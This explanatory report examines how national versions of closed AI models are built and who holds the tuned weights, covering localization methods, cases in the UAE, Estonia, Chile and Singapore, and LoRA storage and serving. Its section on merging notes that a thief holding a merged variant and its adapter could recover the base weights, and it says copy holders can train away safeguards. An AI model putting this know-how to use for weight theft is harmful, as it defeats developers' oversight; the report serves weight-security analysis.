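# National versions of closed AI models: who holds the tuned weights and how many copies need protecting

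## What is a national variant of a closed AI model?

A national variant of an AI model is a version that someone has trained further to suit one country's language, law, culture or state data. Governments tend to ask for something broader, a "national version" of a system such as ChatGPT, and developers can meet that request in quite different ways. Some methods produce a second set of model weights that somebody has to store and guard, while others leave the original model unchanged.

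Few countries can build a frontier model themselves. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the task for the rest as adapting the best available system to their own setting. OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries a customized ChatGPT, "localized in their language and for their culture", along with data centers in their own countries. Neither text commits the company to changing any weights, but eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing the news site Semafor, reports further training of an existing model for the United Arab Emirates.

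### Weights, and access to them

A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, the weights determine what output the model produces for a given input, and training on many examples sets their values. RAND, a US research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

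A closed model is one that customers can use but whose weights the developer does not publish. Customers reach it through a website or an API, an interface that lets their software send text and get text back. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it gave outsiders API access to keep the weights under control, and distributed them to nobody but its partner Microsoft.

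When a ministry uses a model through an API, the developer runs the model and can log the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. A ministry with its own copy of the weights, or anyone who steals that copy, can run the model on their own servers without the developer monitoring them. Whoever holds a copy can also train away the safeguards and share the file, and the developer cannot recall it. NTIA made these points about openly published weights, but they apply equally to a single partner or thief because they depend only on having the weights. Hardware somewhat limits who can run a copy, since the largest models generally need a data center.

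States can have a legitimate reason to want to hold the weights themselves. A state that runs a model locally does not have to send any data to the developer, which matters if the data are tax files or court records.

In an intermediate arrangement, the customer uploads training examples and the developer uses them to train the model. This produces new weights, which the developer keeps and the customer never holds, though the customer gets the right to query the tuned model.

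The base model is the developer's general model, including any safety training it has had. A derivative is any set of weights produced by training the base model further. A national variant is therefore a derivative, and a localized product that involved no further training is not a national variant, even if it is branded as one.

### Seven ways to localize a model

Suppose the labor ministry of an Arabic-speaking country wants an assistant for the public that answers in the dialect people speak and cites the article of the labor code that currently applies. The table lists methods from shallowest to deepest.

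| Method | What the engineers change | New weights? | What it could do for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go in front of every query | No | Ask for the dialect, a polite register, and citations |
| Retrieval | Software finds relevant passages in a document store and adds them to the query | No | Supply the current text of the code |
| Output filter | A check on each answer before the user sees it | None in the main model, though the filter may be a small model itself | Catch citations that do not match the code |
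| Adapter | A small file of added weights, useless without the base model | Yes, a small set | Teach the dialect |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight, using a comparatively small set of examples | Yes, a complete set | Teach the dialect and the style of answer |
| Continued pretraining | Usually every weight, using a large body of raw text | Yes, normally a complete set | Teach the dialect from a large archive |
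| New tokenizer | The table that splits text into units, and the weights attached to those units | Yes, normally a complete set after retraining | Make the language cheaper and faster to process |

The four methods at the bottom overlap in practice. "Fine-tuning" and "continued pretraining" describe the training, while "adapter" describes how engineers store the result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, trained small open models on both raw text and question-answer pairs, and stored the changes as adapters in each case. A contract for "fine-tuning" therefore doesn't specify whether there will be a second complete model.

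### The labor code

A model's knowledge of the law ends with its training data. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a paper on legal search, surveys models trained specifically for law and finds this limitation in all of them, because their weights don't change when legislatures amend statutes. With retrieval, the ministry replaces a file in the document store, and the model can use the new text in its next answer.

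In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured the difference on German law. They wrote 115 questions about provisions that had changed after November 1, 2024, and put them to models whose training data ended earlier. In one question, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email. The objection is valid, but until the end of 2024 it would have needed a signed letter. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time without help, 47% with ordinary web search, and 83% with retrieval from a store of dated statutes.

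The unaided score of 40% overstates the model's ability, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. None of the unaided answers earned full marks for legal reasoning. With retrieval, a little under half did. That is a large improvement, but a ministry would still want to review the answers before publishing them.

Matching by meaning and picking sections from a table of contents worked about equally well. Both systems took the date of the facts from the question and discarded any version of the law not in force then. When Prior and colleagues removed that filter on a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially. The ministry would need the same filter, since a dispute over a dismissal three years ago may depend on the old wording of the law.

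They did not test fine-tuning, so the comparison with training comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters. The models answered four-option questions on events of 2024, which they could not have seen. One of them, Mistral-7B, began at 28% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Continued pretraining on articles about the events raised its accuracy to 32%, while retrieval raised it to 65%.

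Supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs did better still, at 81%. That is only weak evidence against the view that retrieval suits changing facts best, because the model had in effect practised for the test. Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both sets came from the same event descriptions and used the same multiple-choice format. A ministry that wanted the same benefit would have to write new questions and answers after each amendment and then train again. Continued pretraining, the closest equivalent to simply feeding the code into the model, helped very little here. These were small models with adapter training, and a frontier model might absorb more.

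Developers can organize training around changes in the law. Prior and colleagues describe an earlier system, LexTempus, that freezes the main model and adds a new adapter whenever the legal text changes, so that the old law remains available for old cases. LexTempus still needs the new text and a training run before it can reflect a change. Retrieval needs only the text, and it provides a passage that a citizen or an official can check.

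None of this makes retrieval reliable by itself. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system very close to the ministry's assistant, tested with 231 questions on the Vietnamese Labour Code and its decrees and a store of 953 articles. For questions in Vietnamese, the top five search results included at least one of the right articles 69% of the time. On average, they included about 40% of the articles needed for a full answer. Both figures are upper bounds, because the scoring matched only article numbers, and the same number recurs across different decrees.

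Their results are also relevant to the gap between a spoken dialect and the formal language of statutes. English questions against the Vietnamese text found 36% of the needed articles, and translating the questions first brought the figure back to 39%. A search method closer to keyword matching fell to 3%. Dialect and Standard Arabic are much closer to each other than English and Vietnamese, so the ministry's loss would presumably be smaller, but converting questions into formal Arabic before searching looks like a simple precaution.

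Nguyen and colleagues also added an output filter. It split each answer into claims, checked them against the retrieved articles and had the model rewrite any that contradicted those articles or cited one the search had not found. This kind of filter cannot supply an article that the search missed, and citation scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no reliable gain on the other measures.

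Governments may also want filters to keep out content that local law forbids. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT omits something for legal reasons, it will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It also says that localization may change language or tone but not the balance of facts. These limits apply to a national version whichever method produces it.

### The dialect

Dialect affects how every sentence is written, and no single document contains it. The easiest approach to try is a prompt that asks the model to use the dialect.

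In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to continue short conversations in the dialect of a named country, covering 13 countries in all. The replies scored 0.96 and 0.92 out of 1 for quality, but an automatic language identifier matched them to the exact dialect only 45% and 51% of the time. Both measurements are unreliable. GPT-5 judged the quality of all the replies, including its own, and the identifier recognized only about three quarters of the two models' Standard Arabic as Standard Arabic, so some of the apparent dialect failures may be identification errors.

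Prompting for cultural values also has mixed results. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with the cultural profiles of six countries. Telling a model which culture to adopt reduced its total distance from those profiles for seven of the eight models, but unevenly, and the models ended up closest to the United States. A prompt for France also moved them closer to the American profile.

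If native speakers find the prompted dialect wrong, the ministry has a reason to train the model. Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, trained adapters for Jais-2, an open Arabic model with 8 billion parameters. They scored text by multiplying a rating of how dialectal it was by a rating of how well it fit the requested dialect. For Moroccan Arabic, an adapter trained on 10,000 plain sentences raised the score from 0.18 to 0.44. Merging it with a second adapter, trained on translations, lowered the score to 0.38 but made translation much better.

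They then had the model write 20 answers to each prompt and kept the most dialectal one, which raised the merged version's score from 0.38 to 0.51 without further training. That gain partly reflects the selection method, because they used the same measure to choose the answers and to score them. A high dialect score also doesn't guarantee a good model. For Syrian Arabic, a version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.78 on dialect but translated very poorly.

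Other attempts at training produced smaller gains. When Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on their dialogues, exact dialect matches rose from 6% to 13% for Llama 3.1 and from 16% to 17% for Gemma 2, far below what the two closed models scored with only a prompt. So training can improve dialect, at least in small models with room to improve. Neither study trained a closed frontier model, and it remains unclear how much a national variant of one would gain over a good prompt.

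A new tokenizer changes the model more deeply than any of this. The tokenizer cuts text into units, and each unit has its own row in a table of weights. If the table has few units for a language, words break into many fragments, and each fragment adds processing time and expense. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025), which uses Estonian as an example, argues that adapting a model effectively to a language means updating the tokenizer along with the weights. Engineers can add units to the existing table or replace it, and *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) adds units to keep the model's ability in its original languages.

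The work is considerable. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model at Liquid AI. They gave each new vocabulary entry its own row of numbers, initially the average of the rows for the fragments it replaced. They trained only the new rows on 600 billion units of text, then the whole model on 400 billion more. The larger vocabulary reduced the number of units needed for Hindi text by a factor of 2.4 and for Thai by a factor of 4.

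Liquid AI was changing its own model, which is small enough to run on a phone or laptop, where a large vocabulary uses a lot of the available resources. Smith and colleagues note that big cloud models have room for broad vocabularies from the start. A ministry that builds on a big cloud model would seldom need a new tokenizer, and could hardly make one without the developer's help.

It would be sensible for the ministry to start with a prompt and a dated store of statutes, then add an adapter if the dialect still sounds wrong, keeping the law in the store either way. The ministry may well get its national version without anyone making a new model. If someone does train one, the next questions are who holds the new weights, what the tuning reveals about the base model, and how many copies exist at the end.

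## Which governments have sought one, and what have they received?

The United Arab Emirates made the clearest request for a national version of a closed frontier model, but there is no public evidence that it has received one. Estonia has a version of ChatGPT adapted for its schools, perhaps without any change to the weights. Chile has an agreement on training civil servants and supporting startups. The best-documented tuned models went to businesses, and Singapore is the only country where state agencies openly signed up to have models trained on their own data.

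### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the UAE became the first country to join OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with governments. The agreement was about computing power and access. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi, built with partners including the local AI conglomerate G42, and a plan to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

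Nine months later, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for Semafor that the two companies were working on a ChatGPT that would suit the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him that the company was designing a fine-tuned version for the government's use. The details about political outlook and speech restrictions came from unnamed people familiar with the project. One person who worked on it told him that the UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but Albergotti does not report that OpenAI agreed to this. He notes that the parties were still working out the details.

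G42 has close ties to both the UAE government and OpenAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, invested in OpenAI in October 2025.

It is unclear what kind of derivative this would be. Albergotti writes that OpenAI avoids the cost of retraining its models for local markets and instead "adds new layers" in post-training, the stage after initial training on a huge body of text. Taken literally, new layers would be added weights, rather like an adapter. The phrase could also loosely describe another round of fine-tuning, which might produce a complete second set of weights. A person familiar with OpenAI's technique told him that subtle adjustments can make better use of dialect samples already in the original training data, which fits either reading.

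According to the same article, OpenAI would also keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adjusted only where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and would tell users when a restriction applied. A filter or a set of instructions could do that without new weights.

In November 2026, Abu Dhabi and OpenAI announced four agreements. One covers the state oil company ADNOC, another investment analysis at the sovereign investor Mubadala, and a third, a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary, is meant to spread OpenAI's technology through government, business and education. The fourth is a "machine-readable government" project. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), engineers convert a defined set of regulations into a form that software can process, and the system then helps officials check applications for permits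 and certificates. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision.

This is close to the approach that suited the labor ministry in the earlier example, which keeps the law in a store outside the model. The project so far consists of one pilot, on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

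The press accounts of these deals refer to OpenAI's GPT models and do not mention a version tuned for the UAE, but they do describe local computing. According to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, the pilot's model runs on GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, in data centers inside the country.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* gives the terms for organizations that buy this service. Eligible customers can have their content stored in the UAE and processed on GPUs there, although routing, logins and some document handling may happen elsewhere. In late August 2026 OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2, a general model, on these terms, and by late November it offered the GPT-5.6 family, which is also general.

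This doesn't prove that the tuned version was abandoned. The project could be unfinished, and a model reserved for one government might never appear in a help page for business customers. The arrangement means the UAE already hosts weights, because OpenAI cannot run a model on GPUs in the country without loading the weights onto machines there. A state can therefore have a copy of a closed model on its territory without having a national variant.

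### Estonia

Estonia has received a product that students use. Officials wanted a tool that worked well in Estonian, which about a million people speak, and suited the way their schools teach. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation behind the program, added in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that students use chatbots partly as diaries, so the safety advice has to be local. A student in trouble in Tallinn needs the emergency number 112 and the name of an Estonian youth service, not advice to call 911.

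The education ministry looked for a European model first. Riin Saadjärv, its head of education technology, told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the ministry had opened talks with the French developer Mistral, but that Mistral's product could not yet do what the ministry wanted. OpenAI (2025) then announced it would supply ChatGPT Edu, its version for education systems, to secondary schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades.

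A team from the ministry, local universities and OpenAI adapted the app. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organization that advises on digital government, describes the result as the latest ChatGPT model with a different way of answering. The Estonian app asks questions that lead the student toward an answer, whereas ordinary ChatGPT gives as complete an answer as it can.

The available accounts don't establish whether anyone changed the weights to get this behavior. GovInsider reports that AI Leap's development team refines the "system instructions and platform behaviour" in response to feedback, and instructions alone could turn a chatbot into such a tutor. OpenAI describes the pilot as a localized ChatGPT that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, which could be done through instructions, retrieval or training. *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with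 state participation*, published by the public broadcaster's ERR News, refers to a model that Estonia "acquired" from OpenAI. That could suggest the state holds a copy, but the other accounts describe an app built on ChatGPT Edu, for which schools receive user licenses.

The Innovator reports that OpenAI and Google had to sign agreements that bar them from training their language models on student data and require them to store the program's data in agreed data centers. Visak told GovInsider that data moves only within Europe. The companies therefore cannot train an Estonian variant on students' conversations, although they could train one on curricula and textbooks.

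Uptake has been modest. Distribution to students began in January 2026, and by that November about 3,200 of them used the app each week, roughly one in six of those with a license, according to ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*. The foundation considers that solid for a trial. Students told the news portal Delfi that they preferred standard ChatGPT because it answers faster. Better language or deeper training would not obviously fix this, because they are complaining about a feature Estonia asked for.

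Estonia will also soon find out how easily such a product can move to another provider. The agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and the foundation has opened a tender worth up to €2 million for a provider to continue the platform until August 2028. The winner must supply accounts for at least 20,000 students and 10,000 teachers, adapt the product for Estonian schools, and may not train on user data. Instructions and curriculum links can move to another company's model with some rewriting, but any weights OpenAI had tuned could not, because they would be part of OpenAI's model or depend on it.

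### Chile

Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum of understanding for a country partnership with OpenAI on November 17, 2026, with backing from a US Department of Commerce export program. It covers AI in the ministry's own administration, training for civil servants, and help for startups. OpenAI mentions possible support for "adopting new models", which in context appears to mean helping the ministry use models that OpenAI already sells. The memorandum contains no commitment to buy or invest, and the parties will settle access to technology separately.

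A joint committee will choose the first agencies and uses. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) reports that the committee should meet monthly at first and will judge success by time saved, quality of service and user satisfaction. Those are measures for an office software rollout. If the partners were planning a Chilean model, they would probably mention language tests or training data.

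That inference rests on summaries, since the government has not released the text. In Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026), the news agency EFE reports that the opposition deputy Gael Yeomans formally requested the text. She objected that a supplier would help define the state's needs before any tender. The government has said that the training of officials will not use citizens' personal information or confidential state databases, but that assurance may not cover later projects.

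El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026) contrasts Chile with Greece, where the partnership focused on secondary education, and with Australia, where it combined training, support for local industry and new infrastructure. A tuned model does not seem to be a standard part of the program.

Chile has pursued the cultural aim with an open-source model, Latam-GPT, which its National Center for Artificial Intelligence developed using data collected across Latin America. According to The Tico Times' *Chile Launches Latam GPT to Build a Less Biased AI* (2026), Aldo Valle, then the science minister, presented it as a way to counter prejudices in models from elsewhere and depictions of the region as always "looking the same". An open model will appeal less than the best closed ones if those are more capable, but its weights don't need guarding because anyone may download them.

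### Models tuned for a language or a customer

When OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, it gave Japanese businesses early access to a custom GPT-4 optimized for Japanese (OpenAI, 2024). It claimed better translation and summaries, and up to three times the speed of GPT-4 Turbo, its general model at the time. With the model, Speak, an app for learning English, cut its token costs (the charges for each unit of text) by 47%.

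A saving of that size could come from a tokenizer with more Japanese units or from a lower price per unit. OpenAI did not explain how it made the model, and the performance figures are its own.

This version of GPT-4 counts as a national variant, but the announcement does not name a government that ordered it. It does mention Japanese local authorities as users of ordinary ChatGPT. Yokosuka had given nearly all its employees access and had formed a network with 21 other local governments to share what they learned.

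Other developers have also worked through companies. The Japanese technology group Fujitsu built its Takane model on the Command models of Cohere, a Canadian developer. Cohere has done similar work on Korean with LG CNS, the IT services company of South Korea's LG group. In both cases, a large domestic company is the intermediary between the foreign developer and any ministry that wants to use the model, so a government can use a national variant it did not commission.

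In Singapore, two state bodies have joined Forge, Mistral's service for training models on a customer's own data. They are HTX, the science and technology agency for the country's police and other home security services, and DSO National Laboratories, its defense research organization. Their work suggests a different motive from Estonia's, since such agencies may care less about how a model speaks than about whether it understands technical or sensitive material that no public model has seen. Joining the service doesn't establish that either agency has a finished model.

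### Which rules would bind a government-only version?

OpenAI published its approach to localization on February 6, 2026, the same day as Albergotti's article. The company's "red lines" apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. It will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, or eroding civic participation.

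OpenAI's promises mentioned earlier, to preserve the balance of facts and to disclose legal omissions, apply only to products that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. For those products it also promises to identify anything it has added to an answer and to give users easy access to reliable safety-critical information.

The global ChatGPT in the UAE falls under all of these rules. Albergotti imagines a user in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, who asks about gay rights and receives a notice that the request violates local law. That notice would satisfy OpenAI's promise to disclose legally required censorship, but the user still wouldn't get an answer, because OpenAI hasn't promised to refuse such censorship.

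The promises on balance and disclosure would not cover a version that only Emirati officials could use, because their wording limits them to consumer products. If an official asked for a briefing on a regional war, the tuned model could leave out reports that embarrass the monarchy without mentioning the omission. The same omission in the consumer ChatGPT would break those promises.

The red lines do not clearly forbid the slanted briefing either. It could count as manipulating the official who reads it, but governments routinely expect staff to write from an official position, and an official who knows about the slant is hardly deceived. A security service using the model to pick out critics for arrest would be a much clearer case, since OpenAI explicitly names persecution and mass surveillance.

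The stricter rules probably apply only to OpenAI's consumer products, since OpenAI would have little reason to promise objectivity separately for those products if no deployment could depart from it. The argument for a broader reading is that objectivity is a principle in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI writes that the Spec's rules apply everywhere it deploys its models. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating whether a government customer may ask for a political slant.

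A public chatbot that a ministry runs on OpenAI's models is harder to classify. Its users are ordinary citizens, as with ChatGPT, but the ministry provides the service, so the consumer promises again seem not to apply. This gap matters more than the one for officials, because a citizen who asks the labor ministry's assistant about the right to strike cannot know what the ministry asked the developer to change. The red lines on manipulation and civic participation would apply more strongly here, though OpenAI has not published an example of where it would draw them.

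In the table below, "documented" means a party to the arrangement has stated the point publicly, "reported" means it comes from a journalist citing unnamed sources, and "undisclosed" means it cannot be determined from public accounts.

| Country | Entry | Status | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | General GPT models run on GPUs inside the country | Documented | OpenAI |
| UAE | OpenAI is designing a tuned version for the government | Reported | Unnamed OpenAI officials, to Albergotti |
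| UAE | The government hopes for a political line that matches the monarchy's | Reported | One unnamed person, to Albergotti |
| UAE | Delivery of the tuned version, and the form of its weights | Undisclosed | |
| Estonia | Schools use a localized ChatGPT | Documented | OpenAI and the AI Leap Foundation |
| Estonia | Whether the adaptation changed any weights | Undisclosed | |
| Chile | Agreement on adoption, training and startups, with no commitment to buy | Documented | OpenAI and the Chilean government |
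| Chile | Full text of the agreement | Undisclosed | |
| Japan | Custom GPT-4 for Japanese, offered to businesses in 2024 | Documented | OpenAI |
| Japan | Takane, built on Cohere's Command models | Documented | Fujitsu and Cohere |
| South Korea | Work on Korean-language models | Documented | Cohere and LG CNS |
| Singapore | HTX and DSO joined Forge | Documented | Mistral |
| Singapore | What the two agencies have trained | Undisclosed | |

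## When does localization create another full copy of the weights?

Localization creates another full copy when someone stores the tuned model as one complete set of weights. Full fine-tuning normally produces such a copy, while an adapter adds one only if engineers merge it into the base model or install the base model at a new site to run it. An adapter is usually enough to change how a model writes, but adding a language the model can barely use may take more than an adapter.

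### What tuning changes

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning replaces each matrix W with W + D, where D is a matrix of the same size that holds the change to every weight. Most of those changes may be tiny, but the tuned model has as many weights as the original.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts what D can be. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze W and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA serves as D. If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, B might have 16,384 rows and 16 columns, and A might have 16 rows and 16,384 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. The number 16 is the rank, written r. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model.

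In this example, W has 268,435,456 weights, while B and A together have 524,288, or 1/512 as many. If a model with a trillion weights consisted entirely of such matrices, each with a rank-16 adapter, the model would take up 1 TB at one byte per weight. The adapters together would take up about 3.9 GB at two bytes per weight and fit on a cheap memory stick. Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish these dimensions, so the example only gives a sense of scale.

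Real adapters vary a lot in size. Hu and colleagues cut what they had to store for a tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB with a rank-4 adapter on only some of the matrices. NVIDIA's *Customization Concepts* gives about 140 GB for a fully tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 100 to 500 MB for an adapter. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so a rank-256 adapter for the trillion-weight model would be 62.5 GB.

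Training can also leave extra copies. For full fine-tuning, NVIDIA advises customers to allow disk space of about three times the size of the base model, to hold the base, an intermediate version and the final output. For adapter training, it advises about one and a half times. Anyone counting copies would need to check whether the engineers deleted the intermediate ones.

### Merging

BA has the same dimensions as W, so engineers can add the two and save the sum as a merged variant, a complete model that runs without a separate adapter file. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage because a merged model does no extra computation when it answers. For security, a merged variant is equivalent to a fully tuned one, because a thief who takes it can run it immediately.

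Merging can also be reversed by subtracting BA from the merged weights, which gives back W. Hu and colleagues propose doing this to switch a server from one task to another. A thief with both a merged variant and its adapter could recover the base model in the same way, apart from small rounding errors. A thief with several merged variants of the same base might be able to recover it without an adapter. Thieves would seldom need to, since a lightly tuned variant should keep most of the base model's abilities.

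### Serving many adapters from one base

If engineers keep the adapters separate, one base model can serve many customers. For an input x, the tuned model computes (W + BA)x, which equals Wx + BAx. W is the same for every customer, so a server can collect queries from an Estonian school and an Emirati ministry, compute Wx for all of them together, and then use the right adapter to add BAx for each, which takes much less computation.

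*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does this by keeping all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and moving only those needed for current queries onto the GPU. On one GPU with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, it handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When each adapter was instead merged into its own copy of the model, the GPU handled 2.04 requests per second with five variants and ran out of memory at 100. *Compress then Serve* (2024) reduces the memory that adapters need by jointly compressing large collections of them, including one of 500.

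Commercial services seem to follow the same economics. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers tune Amazon's Nova models with adapters or in full. According to AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), only models tuned with parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, are available on demand. Customers with fully tuned models have to reserve capacity, which AWS calls provisioned throughput. A developer that serves many countries from its own data centers would have a similar reason to prefer adapters, apart from security.

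The incentive is different for a server with only one customer. Sheng and colleagues found that merging a single adapter was faster than computing BAx separately, and that merging lost its advantage only with more than two adapters. A data center inside one country might well run only one national variant, which would give its engineers a reason to merge.

Even an unmerged adapter needs its base model to run, so local processing still requires a full copy of the weights in the country. An adapter avoids the need for another copy only if it runs somewhere that already has the base model. OpenAI already offers general models on local GPUs in the UAE, so adding an adapter for one of those models there would not require another full copy.

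### When is an adapter enough?

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, even on GPT-3. Most of their tests were fairly easy for a modern model, such as classifying sentences or summarizing conversations.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used harder tasks in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens (units of text) and instruction tuning on question-answer pairs. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, using the best learning rate they found for each method. The table gives the highest share of test problems each method solved, with LoRA at rank 256.

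| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Continued pretraining, math | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Instruction tuning, code | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Instruction tuning, math | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning on question-answer pairs but fell well behind on raw text, where the gap grew with more data. Rank also mattered, and in instruction tuning on code, rank 16 scored only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

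To find out why, Biderman and colleagues examined D after full continued pretraining on code. They needed a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people normally use for LoRA to capture 90% of the variation in D. This shows that full fine-tuning didn't find a low-rank change, but they acknowledge that one could still have worked. They recommended LoRA for instruction tuning and advised against it for continued pretraining.

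In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported more favorable results from newer Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, provided engineers applied it to all layers and used a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. The main comparisons measured how well the models predicted text, which is a cleaner measure than test scores but a weaker indication of answer quality.

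Thinking Machines, an AI company, also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on math problems. Each attempt yields about one bit of information, whether the answer was right, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information. A very small adapter might also be enough if a government mainly wants a different tone or different rules about what to refuse, and the developer trains those through rewards, although these experiments did not test that.

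The same reasoning gives a rough limit for ordinary training. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that memorizing a dataset takes about 1 bit per token. The rank-16 adapter for the trillion-weight model has about 2 billion weights, so it could memorize about 4 billion tokens. A hundred thousand tuning examples of 500 tokens each come to 50 million tokens, well within the limit. Liquid AI retrained its whole model on 400 billion tokens after expanding the vocabulary, which is a hundred times the limit. A model can learn a language without memorizing every sentence, so the practical limit is probably higher.

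There is less direct evidence on languages. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, a 2026 paper, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model that transcribes Swiss German speech. The best LoRA version got 26.28% of words wrong and the fully tuned version 25.60%. On a second measure, which the paper uses to judge final quality, the two were nearly equal, at 13.8% to 13.9%. The paper describes the training data as identical, but its table lists 675 hours of speech for LoRA and 1,367 for full fine-tuning, so the small gap may come from the data. The LoRA adapter was also large, at 640 MB compared with 3.1 GB for the model.

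More complex forms of LoRA don't seem to work much better than the basic method for adapting models to languages. *Which LoRA?* (Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga, 2026) compared basic LoRA with four variants in multilingual instruction tuning and found no significant advantage for the more complex ones.

Hardware limits explain part of the gap in the evidence, because the groups most interested in a small language often cannot afford the comparison that would settle the question. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares ways to adapt models to Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. It includes full fine-tuning, but not for text-generating models above 2.7 billion weights, because the experiments ran on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory.

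An adapter seems to be enough for the labor ministry that wants its assistant to write in dialect, if the base model already handles the language. The improvement in Moroccan Arabic described earlier came from an adapter trained on 10,000 sentences, which is very little data by these standards.

### New languages, and how models forget old ones

A deeper change is easier to justify when the base model has seen little of a language. Training then has to supply vocabulary, grammar and idiom, and perhaps facts about the country. Supervised fine-tuning on question-answer pairs is a poor way to teach these. AWS tells Nova customers that it will not teach a model new facts or jargon, and recommends continued pretraining or retrieval instead. Most of what a state could supply is raw text, such as newspapers and parliamentary records, which suits continued pretraining.

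*Soro* (2026), which describes a Tajik chatbot built on Google's open Gemma 3 models, shows that continued pretraining can sometimes be done with adapters. The chatbot's developers lacked the computing power for full training, so they used LoRA adapters at ranks of 128 and 64. They chose fairly high ranks because they expected that teaching the model a language would require larger changes to the weights than adjusting its behavior.

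Singapore's HTX, the home security technology agency that joined Mistral's Forge, seems to have gone further. Mistral AI says that HTX is building its own model series, Phoenix, pretrained on material about Singapore and on ten languages spoken there. HTX is also fine-tuning existing models. Mistral doesn't say how HTX stores the results, but pretraining on that scale would normally produce complete models.

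A new tokenizer makes a full copy even more likely. The existing model has never processed the new units, so engineers may need to train it on a lot of text, as Liquid AI did. They could store the rows added for those units in a separate file, since 131,072 new rows of 16,384 numbers each would add only about 2.1 billion weights, roughly as many as the rank-16 adapter has.

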